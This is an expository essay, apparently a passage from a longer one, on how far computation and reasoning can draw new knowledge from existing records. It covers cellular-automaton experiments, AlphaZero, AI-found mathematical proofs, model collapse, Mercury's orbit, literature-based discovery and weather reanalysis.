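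This estimate isn't rigorous. The researchers also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates. They then add up the bits needed to describe the differences between the two networks' predictions. This method usually gives a figure several times smaller and takes two to ten times as long, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order. With either method, they vary the size of the network and the length of training, and keep the combination with the shortest total for the computation available.

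### Simple rules that create something to learn

The clearest experiments use a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps from many starting rows, and trained networks to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What a cell does at each step | What the networks found |
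| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Little structure and little randomness; they learned to predict the row almost at once |
| 30 | Turns on if its left neighbour is on or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is on, but not both | No structure and maximum randomness; they made no progress |
| 54 | Flips if either neighbour is on, and otherwise stays the same | A lot of structure and some randomness; they kept improving as training went on |

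Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn how the collisions turn out. The programs for the three rules are about equally long and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn.

In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the 64th row directly, while others also worked out rows along the way. With little computation, direct prediction was better, and it required networks to learn more and more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better with a much shorter description. They had probably learned the rule itself and applied it. Only a reasoner without enough computation to run the rule needs to know about the patterns. Such knowledge substitutes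 for computation, much as remembering Kepler's ellipse saves deriving it again.

Rearranging data can also change how much there is to learn from it. The researchers trained networks on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. When the position came first, the networks had to work out how the game could have reached it, and they learned more structure. After further training, these networks were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

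Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much there is to learn, not whether any of it will be useful. A network trained on rule 54 learns mainly about rule 54. That learning may still help with other tasks. Zhang and colleagues, whom they cite, found that networks trained on complex rules of this type did better on later tasks than networks trained on other rules. The theory is also weaker than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's size, which is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data.

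### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero is a larger example. It started with only the rules of chess. According to Finzi and colleagues, those rules fit in a few hundred bytes, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters.

AlphaZero's network suggests moves for any position and estimates who will win. AlphaZero then searches ahead and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. The network trains to imitate the search's choices and to predict how the game ended. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's 2018 paper reports that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program of the time, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

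A very short program could play even better than AlphaZero by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, so for a reasoner with unlimited computation, the best strategy contains hardly any information beyond the rules. But the program would take far too long to run on any real computer. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation created the information in AlphaZero's network. This seems right, although they only argue the point and didn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity.

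Some of what AlphaZero learned was new to people. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network that were missing from human games, and showed positions illustrating them to four grandmasters. All four then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

Self-play can leave gaps, however, because a program learns mainly about situations it gets into. KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way, plays far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to beat it, which revealed that KataGo badly misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. An amateur player learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program. The rules of Go had implied this weakness, but nobody had done the computation needed to find it.

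### Three long-open problems in mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, without any new measurements.

One was the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) shows that it can. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that narrows, stretches and accelerates until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations have to grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which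 a computer can check every step of a proof.

In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution that *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as stronger. On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any given number, and Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 how accurate it must be if the hypothesis is true. There are too many primes below 10^100 to count one by one, but the formula gives about the first 46 digits of their number correctly.

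Calculating many cases can't replace a proof like this. Apart from some very small numbers, the same formula gives slightly too many primes in every case anyone has calculated exactly. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes give too few, and later calculations suggest that this first happens around 10^316.

In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere matches the ordinary sphere smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the six accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

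### How much of this was thinking alone?

None of these systems started from axioms alone. OpenAI's agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet, so they had centuries of recorded mathematics to work with. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One of the two Poincaré proofs uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison helped to invent. According to Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), that proof also follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop.

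People also dispute how much the Navier–Stokes agents owed to others' unpublished ideas. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Whoever deserves the credit, the result came from existing knowledge and computation.

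A proof may count as knowledge even when nobody understands it. Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper. The reason given, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the steps.

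The theorem is already knowledge, since anyone can apply it to new cases. The ideas in the proof, which might help with other problems, are mostly not yet available to people. A readable explanation would add no information to the code in Shannon's sense, but it would add a great deal for a mathematician with limited time.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of work because a system can check its results without anything from outside the computer. A proof checker can reject every false step, so the system can try millions of bad ideas and still end up with a correct result.

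### Where simulation stops

The Navier–Stokes proof also shows a limit of thinking alone. As OpenAI points out, no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the proof identifies a situation in which the equations stop describing fluids. Finding out what water would do there requires a theory that includes individual molecules, which people built from measurements.

A simulation has the same limitation, because it works out what follows from the rules and starting conditions it is given. If those are right, the results may be both true of the world and new to everyone. More computation can make the results more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the rules or starting conditions.

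In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. He is responding to people who expect AI to become superintelligent by practising in simulations, as chess programs did. Simulating chess takes no such data because its rules fully describe the game, but a simulated patient would need thousands of measured reaction rates. Errors in a few of them could make a poisonous drug look safe.

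The history of nuclear weapons supports Lee. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 and turned to simulation to check that its weapons would still work. The simulations use records from more than a thousand earlier explosions and new laboratory experiments that measure how the materials behave.

Lee's objection is weaker when a few general laws cover many cases. The path of a space probe depends on a few masses, positions and speeds, and engineers can simulate thousands of possible routes before choosing one. A simulation can also be useful when nobody knows the exact values. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while randomly varying the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties. The hand then worked in reality, though it completed only about 20 percent of the hardest scrambles. For friction, the training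 needed only a range that included the true value.

Knowing a system's rules perfectly isn't enough to work out what state it is in. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simplified description of air circulating as it is heated from below. Small differences in this system grow so fast that each unit of time wipes out about 1.3 bits of information about the starting point. The model received the starting point to 10 bits per coordinate and had to predict the state about 33 time units later, when about 43 bits had been lost. It did no better than a model that never saw the starting point. But it did learn roughly how often the system visits each region in the long run, which gives the butterfly shape the equations are famous for. Computation could reveal this shape, but predicting the particular state would have required measuring the starting point to about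 13 more decimal places.

### Training on a model's own output

The same limits apply when a model learns from data that it generated itself. Suppose a researcher measures 100 people to estimate the average height in a city where heights typically differ from the average by 7 centimetres. The estimate will typically be off by 0.7 centimetres. The researcher then discards the measurements, generates 100 artificial heights around the estimate, and averages those to get a new estimate. Each repetition adds more random error, so after 100 rounds the typical error is 7 centimetres.

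If the researcher instead keeps all the data, real and artificial, each new batch has less influence than the one before, and the typical error never exceeds about 0.9 centimetres, however many rounds there are. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proved that the same pattern holds for a standard method of fitting straight-line relationships, and found similar behaviour in language models. In the height example, keeping all the data still never brings the typical error below the original 0.7 centimetres, because the artificial people contain no new information about the city, which follows from the data processing inequality.

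The best-known experiment on this replaced most of the real data with model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare words and facts tend to disappear first, because if one model happens not to produce them, the next can't learn them. Keeping a tenth of the original text in every round made the damage much smaller.

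Training on generated text can help when that text makes existing information easier to learn. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite web pages in clearer styles, such as questions and answers. A new model trained on both the original and rewritten pages learned about three times as fast as one trained on the originals alone. The rewriting couldn't add observations of the world, but the new model had limited computation, so it could benefit from processing that another model had already done.

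A reliable way of rejecting bad output also helps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted millions of mathematical problems and learned from the proofs that Lean, a proof checker, accepted. Programmers can similarly reject bad code by running tests on it. These checks remove many of the model's mistakes, so it doesn't simply copy its own habits.

Outside mathematics and games, the value of checking a model's output depends on where the check comes from. A model might propose new drug molecules and train on those that a simulator predicts will work. It will then learn to propose molecules that match the simulator's predictions, even where those predictions are wrong. If a laboratory tests the molecules instead, the results are new data.

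## How much undiscovered knowledge lies in records already made?

Existing records, like a set of axioms, can support conclusions that nobody has drawn. The undiscovered knowledge in them is every such conclusion that a good enough reasoner could reach. Nobody can list these conclusions without first drawing them, so most of the evidence about them comes from past cases in which the observations were made long before the conclusion was drawn.

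### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier compared Newton's theory with about 150 years of records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. He found that the orbit was turning 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer, later corrected the excess to about 43.

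Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter was orbiting closer to the Sun, and observers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan. In 1894 Asaph Hall noted that the excess would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but calculations of the Moon's orbit later ruled this out. Le Verrier and Hall could each adjust a number in their proposals to fit the excess.

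General relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, has no such number. It gives an extra turn per orbit, in radians, of

6π × (v/c)² / (1 − e²)

Here v is the speed of a planet on a circular orbit of the same size (47.9 kilometres a second for Mercury), c is the speed of light and e measures how stretched the ellipse is (0.206). The result is about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Astronomers in 1859 had good values for all of these quantities, so Le Verrier could have done the calculation in a few minutes if he had known the formula.

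He could hardly have found the formula himself. Einstein built on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which dates from the 1860s, and on special relativity. Physicists had also made relevant measurements since 1859, such as Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, which failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. So for much of the 56 years, physicists lacked data as well as ideas. For about the last ten, knowledge seems to have been almost the only thing missing.

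### Can old data support a new theory?

Physicists counted Mercury's orbit among the best evidence for general relativity, but Bayes' rule seems to imply that it couldn't support the theory. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a reasoner who is certain of some data D gives it a probability of 1. Then P(D | H) is also 1, and Bayes' rule reduces to P(H | D) = P(H). Since astronomers had known about the excess precession of Mercury's orbit for decades, it couldn't make any new theory more probable. This is the problem of old evidence, and if it had no solution, old records could never support a new theory.

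One Bayesian reply, which Colin Howson defended, is to use the probability that the reasoner would have assigned to the data without already knowing them. This is close to how scientists talk. But it's unclear what Einstein would have believed if nobody had noticed the excess, or whether he would have had the same theory.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein did learn something in November 1915, namely that his theory implies the excess. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Einstein had given the theory a 10 percent chance of being true, and thought the calculation had a 90 percent chance of coming out close to 43 arcseconds if the theory was true and a 5 percent chance if it was false. Getting 43 should then have raised his confidence to 67 percent. The calculation could have failed, since Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had got only 18 arcseconds from a 1913 draft of the theory.

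Garber has to drop the assumption that reasoners are logically omniscient, which loses little because no real reasoner is. His account explains why Einstein's confidence rose that week, but not why the excess still supports the theory for physicists who have known about both for years.

A third reply works better for that. It is to ask how probable the theory was before considering any of the data, and how well it predicts all of them. Solomonoff's predictor does this automatically, because it weights every hypothesis before the first observation. People can only approximate it, and somebody who built a theory to fit the data will be tempted to give it too high a starting weight. A theory can fit the data and still be false, as when astronomers explained Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist.

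### Magnesium diboride

Chemists had been making magnesium diboride, a simple compound, since the early 1950s, and suppliers sold it as a powder. In January 2001 Jun Akimitsu's group in Tokyo announced that it superconducts, meaning it carries electric current without resistance, below 39 kelvin (−234 °C). The previous record for an ordinary metallic compound, 23 kelvin, had stood since 1973. Other laboratories bought the powder and confirmed the result within weeks.

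Reading every paper on the compound would not have shown that it superconducts, because nobody had recorded its resistance at low temperatures. In 1957 two chemists published its heat capacity from about 18 kelvin to room temperature. That range includes the superconducting transition, but heat capacity changes only slightly there, and the chemists weren't looking for superconductivity. Theorists explained the effect soon after the announcement with methods that already existed, so a good calculation in the 1990s might have identified the compound as a candidate, though somebody would still have had to cool a sample and test it.

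That check was easy, but there were thousands of other compounds to try. A physicist who put this one's chances at one in a thousand would have expected to gain only about 0.01 bits of information from testing it. The existing records could have raised that estimate, but they couldn't replace the measurement.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 how published papers can suggest what to test. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow so much that the skin turns white. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, and platelets that clumped easily. Papers on fish oil reported that eating it made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found none that proposed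 treating Raynaud's with fish oil. He called such a link "undiscovered public knowledge".

The method starts from a disease C and finds the bodily changes B that go with it. It then searches other papers for a substance A that affects B, and checks that nobody has already connected A with C. But it produces too many candidates. If a disease has links to 200 bodily changes and each of those has links to 200 substances, there are 40,000 chains. Most won't lead to a treatment, because a substance that changes something found in patients doesn't necessarily treat their disease.

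In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cold water no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. Swanson's hypothesis was reasonable, but he could not have learned from the papers he connected which patients it would hold for.

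### Why such knowledge stays hidden

The two halves of Swanson's idea were in separate literatures. Hardly anyone thought to ask whether magnesium diboride was a superconductor. Astronomers constantly asked why Mercury's orbit departed from predictions, but they lacked the concept of curved spacetime.

Sometimes the records exist but never reach the people who could use them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94 percent of the trials in the journals appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA considered only 51 percent of all the trials positive. A careful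 reader might have suspected the bias, but could not have corrected it by reasoning from the journals alone.

### What AI systems have found in the literature

Language models have read far more papers than any person, so they seem well suited to joining separate literatures. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked it why certain small pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria in virus-like shells, turn up in so many species. In unpublished laboratory work, the group had already found that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. After two days, the system ranked this hypothesis first.

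*New Scientist* then reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group, which described how these pieces of DNA steal tails. The researchers had assumed that the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. Penadés said that the system put together bits that had all been published already. The result is a good example of Swanson's kind of discovery, though an easier one than the headlines suggested.

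The co-scientist's ideas for treating liver scarring led to a similar argument. Some of the drugs it suggested worked in liver tissue grown at Stanford, but a researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that these drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In the laboratory, the drug helped retinal cells clear debris. Robin had chosen it using results from a first round of experiments as well as the literature, and researchers had already studied related drugs for macular degeneration.

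In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions already in print. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful, because it found solutions he had missed.

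By May 2026 an AI system had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. According to Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance with some small new abstractions, although the system still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

Individual cases like these depend on somebody choosing to report them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a more systematic test in astronomy. Several methods generated research questions from papers published up to a cutoff date, and judges compared the questions with later papers. When a language model wrote the questions directly, later papers touched on 96 percent of them, compared with 73 percent for questions from random templates. But later papers answered only 15 percent of the model's questions, compared with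 39 percent of those from a method that built questions from the pattern of evidence in the earlier papers. Later papers also overturned the assumption behind 13 percent of this method's questions and none of the model's.

Mao concludes that the language model recalled well which topics became popular, but had little ability to predict specifics. The percentages are unreliable, because two human judges agreed barely more often than chance. The comparison between methods was consistent across three different AI judges.

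Predicting what researchers will do next is also easier than finding what they have overlooked. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) describes a model that was trained on materials reported up to 2015, 2018 or 2020 and gave useful guidance on which new materials chemists would report later. Some of that success could come from the model learning chemists' habits.

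### Models trained only on old text

A modern language model was trained on text about relativity, so its ability to explain Mercury's orbit proves little. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to disguise such questions by rewriting landmark ideas as puzzles without the usual technical vocabulary. But removing the names can also remove the ability being tested. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted an existing theory, as Einstein reinterpreted Lorentz's existing equations. It was right 87 percent of the time with the names visible and 48 percent with them hidden, where guessing would give 50. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula revealed it.

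A cleaner test is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a cutoff of 1911 to see whether the model arrives at general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI systems can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has come closest to running this test. Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900, then gave it extra training on physics. For one version, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, that training included reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. Zhang reports that Hla then prompted the model with phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and with Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. The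 model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible period prose with no apparent understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter, while a physicist in 1899 faced them mixed in with hundreds of others. Training data can also include text from after the cutoff. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model was trained on some later data, so Hla also made a stricter version.

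Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. One of their stated aims is to run discovery tests, but they haven't reported results from any. Despite their filtering, some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations got into the model. Later facts can get in through misdated documents, new introductions to old books, and modern software for reading scanned pages, which sometimes inserts them.

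Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two of their own model's leaks to journals that the library had filed under the year the series began, so volumes from decades later got through. One leak concerned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They also asked several models about 1,744 historical events. This table shows how often each model could add correct information about events before and after its cutoff:

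| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events | Later events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |

More has probably leaked into TypewriterLM's training text than its few descriptions of later events suggest, because it can describe only a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at that same rate, the text covers around 3 percent of the later events. An average over wars and elections is also weak evidence about physics, where one stray encyclopedia article on relativity could ruin the test.

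Failure is also hard to interpret. The text that Luo and colleagues used is all in English, and scientific papers make up only 0.13 percent of it, although the books also include some science. Einstein, Planck, Mach and Riemann read and wrote mainly in German. TypewriterLM scored 43 percent on easy school science questions, compared with 77 percent for a small modern model. A person with so little scientific education wouldn't have discovered relativity either. So far, these experiments mainly show that the models are too weak for this test.

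### Is inventing a hypothesis a separate step?

Some researchers expect stronger models to fail as well. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that their design makes them incapable of abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something puzzling.

The main evidence is Einstein's route to general relativity. When he started in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost all observations. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had very little error to reduce, and might have explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Einstein instead imagined a person falling freely, who would feel no gravity, and inferred that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of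 the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that inventing those assumptions takes something like physical experience. Zahavy therefore proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act.

The opposing view is that discovery is a form of compression, the search for a shorter description of more phenomena. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that people made some landmark discoveries using the wrong principles, or without the principles we now associate with them. On this view, a result's value depends on how much it explains, regardless of how its discoverer reached it. Einstein also had more to compress than a list of errors, because Newton's theory did not explain the match between inertia and gravity, which experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion.

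Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight. The 1913 draft replaced Newton's one equation with ten complicated ones, and a system that always preferred the shorter theory would have rejected it. This is a good objection to a system that insists on improvement at every step, but a search can keep an unpromising theory for a while to see whether it improves. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) instead places the difficulty at the point where small corrections can no longer resolve a theory's contradictions and the theory needs new axioms.

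Solomonoff's predictor never has to invent a hypothesis, but people and language models can consider only a few, and finding a good one may take most of the effort. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast expanse of falsehoods beyond it. Zahavy's argument shows that a reasoner can't cross that expanse by fitting data more closely, but not that physical intuition is the only way across. A system could also make many guesses and use old records to reject the bad ones, just as records of Mercury's orbit ruled out Einstein's 1913 draft theory.

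### How many open questions could existing records settle?

Mercury, magnesium diboride and fish oil are famous because somebody succeeded. People rarely write about the months they spent searching old records and finding nothing, so we can't use a list of successes to estimate what share of open questions such searches could settle. Ten successes might come from a hundred attempts or from a million. The list is also biased in the other direction, because nobody can count the conclusions that everyone is still missing.

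Benchmarks don't yet measure how much undiscovered knowledge existing records hold. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives AI systems the data behind published findings and hides the conclusions, so the data are guaranteed to contain something to find. It also acknowledges that a model may have read the original papers, and that any claim the model makes still needs new data to confirm it. Mao counts a question as answered whether later papers used old or new observations. Weather researchers can get a better measure in their own field by reanalyzing old observations with new models.

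For science in general, a fairer estimate would start with a random sample of questions that were open in, say, 1990. For each question settled since then, historians would check whether the answer depended on any observation made after 1990. If about 5 percent of the answers did not, it would take about 450 questions to measure that share to within two percentage points. The result would still be a minimum, because the records of 1990 might hold undiscovered answers to some of the questions that remain open.

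## When a forecast fails, is it data or knowledge that is missing?

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where people can change the data and the knowledge separately and measure the effect of each. Forecasting centres have kept decades of observations, so they can run new software on old data and compare the resulting forecasts with the weather that followed.

A weather forecast starts with observations from weather stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites. Data assimilation combines them into a starting state, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, and a model then calculates how that state will change. The observations are data, and the assimilation method and the model are knowledge. The starting state depends on both, so a bad one may come from too few observations or from a poor way of combining them.

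### How observations become a starting state

Even with millions of observations a day, most of the atmosphere goes unmeasured at any given moment. Data assimilation fills the gaps with a short forecast from the previous starting state, then corrects it where there are observations. For a single temperature, the calculation is:

estimate = (forecast/a² + reading/b²) / (1/a² + 1/b²)

Here a is the typical error of the forecast and b is the typical error of the reading. If the forecast is 10 °C with an error of 1 degree, and the reading is 12 °C with an error of 2 degrees, the estimate is 10.4 °C. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source alone. Where there is no reading, the estimate is the forecast.

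*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how a modern system combines observations with a short forecast for the whole globe. The system takes all the observations from a 12-hour window and adjusts the state at the start of the window so that the model run from it comes as close as possible to the observations without straying too far from the forecast.

ERA5 is a reanalysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made it by running one version of this software over decades of old observations. It uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021 (Bell, 2026, *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*). ECMWF's *Newsletter #175* shows that it reproduces a severe storm over Portugal and Spain in 1941, although it had no measurements from higher up in the atmosphere for that time. *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940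 to 2022* calls the result for the Southern Hemisphere in those years "mainly statistical". The weather ERA5 gives there is plausible, but often not what occurred.

Machine-learned weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather now match or beat physics-based models on many measures. They still depend on knowledge of physics, because they train on the ERA5 dataset, and a physics-based model helped to produce every value in it.

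### New methods on old observations

Kistler, Kalnay and colleagues (1999) used a reanalysis to find out how good old forecasts could have been. They ran the 1995 system of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), at a lower resolution, on observations from 1948 onwards, and made an eight-day forecast every five days. They scored the forecasts by anomaly correlation, which measures how well predicted departures from normal weather match the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually consider anything above 0.6 useful.

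In the Northern Hemisphere, observations from the mid-1950s were good enough for useful five-day forecasts, but NCEP's actual forecasts didn't reach that level until the mid-1980s. For about thirty years, the observations could have supported better forecasts than anyone was making. Computation was part of what was missing, since no computer of the 1950s could have run a 1995 forecasting model.

One of the forecasts happened to start four days before a storm that devastated the north-eastern United States in November 1950. Forecasters at the time had missed it even at short range. The 1995 system predicted that a strong storm would develop on the East Coast, although it got some details of the storm's depth and position wrong. Earlier in 1950, researchers had made the first computer forecasts, on a machine called ENIAC. Lynch recreated all four in *The ENIAC Forecasts* and found that, by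 one standard measure of error, three were less accurate than assuming that the weather wouldn't change.

In *Global observations and forecast skill*, Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005) estimate that using modern methods on Northern Hemisphere observations from 1950 to 1970 adds about two days of useful forecasts. In the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, they say better methods could have helped only marginally because observations were so sparse. Uppala (2005) reports a similar contrast from another reanalysis, in which northern forecasts were skilful well beyond the first few days in every year, while southern forecasts improved markedly with the new observations of the 1970s.

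Kistler and colleagues also held the method fixed and compared forecasts made from the observations of 1957–67 with forecasts made from those of 1987–97. The newer observations, which included satellite data, extended useful forecasts by 12 hours in the Northern Hemisphere and 24 hours in the Southern Hemisphere.

The southern figure is too low because the researchers compared each forecast with the reanalysis for the day it predicted, and where there were few observations, the reanalysis was itself mostly a forecast by the same model. As Bengtsson and colleagues point out, a forecast would appear perfect if there were no observations at all. A rough correction by Kistler and colleagues takes about another 2.5 days off the older southern forecasts, which raises the gain from newer data to about 3.5 days.

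### Removing observations

Bengtsson and colleagues ran a more controlled test by removing types of observation from the same period. For each set of observations, they made 360 week-long forecasts for the winter of 1990–91 and scored the predicted large-scale flow about five kilometres up against the reanalysis that used all the observations.

| Observations used | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
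| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface, balloons and aircraft, but no satellites | About 6 hours of skill lost | Forecasts start with the error that the full system reaches after 3.5 days |
| Satellites and surface pressure | About 24 hours lost | About 12 hours lost |
| Surface only | Forecasts start with the error that the full system reaches after 6 days | Almost no skill from the start |

In the north, satellites provide much of the same information as balloons and aircraft. Losing either source shortens the useful range of forecasts by a day at most, but losing both makes forecasts nearly useless. A test that removes only one source at a time can therefore make each look dispensable.

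The results also depend on what people want to forecast. Even with all the observations, forecasts put fewer than half of individual storms in the right place at the right time after about two or three days.

### What caused the improvement?

Large-scale forecasts improved by three or four days over the 25 years to 2005, according to Bengtsson and colleagues. In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) tried to separate the causes of 30 years of improvement at one centre. They used forecasts from ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5. ERA-Interim's method never changed, so they attributed any improvement in its forecasts to better observations. They concluded that better models contributed most, better starting states made a large contribution around 2000, and changes in the observations mattered less.

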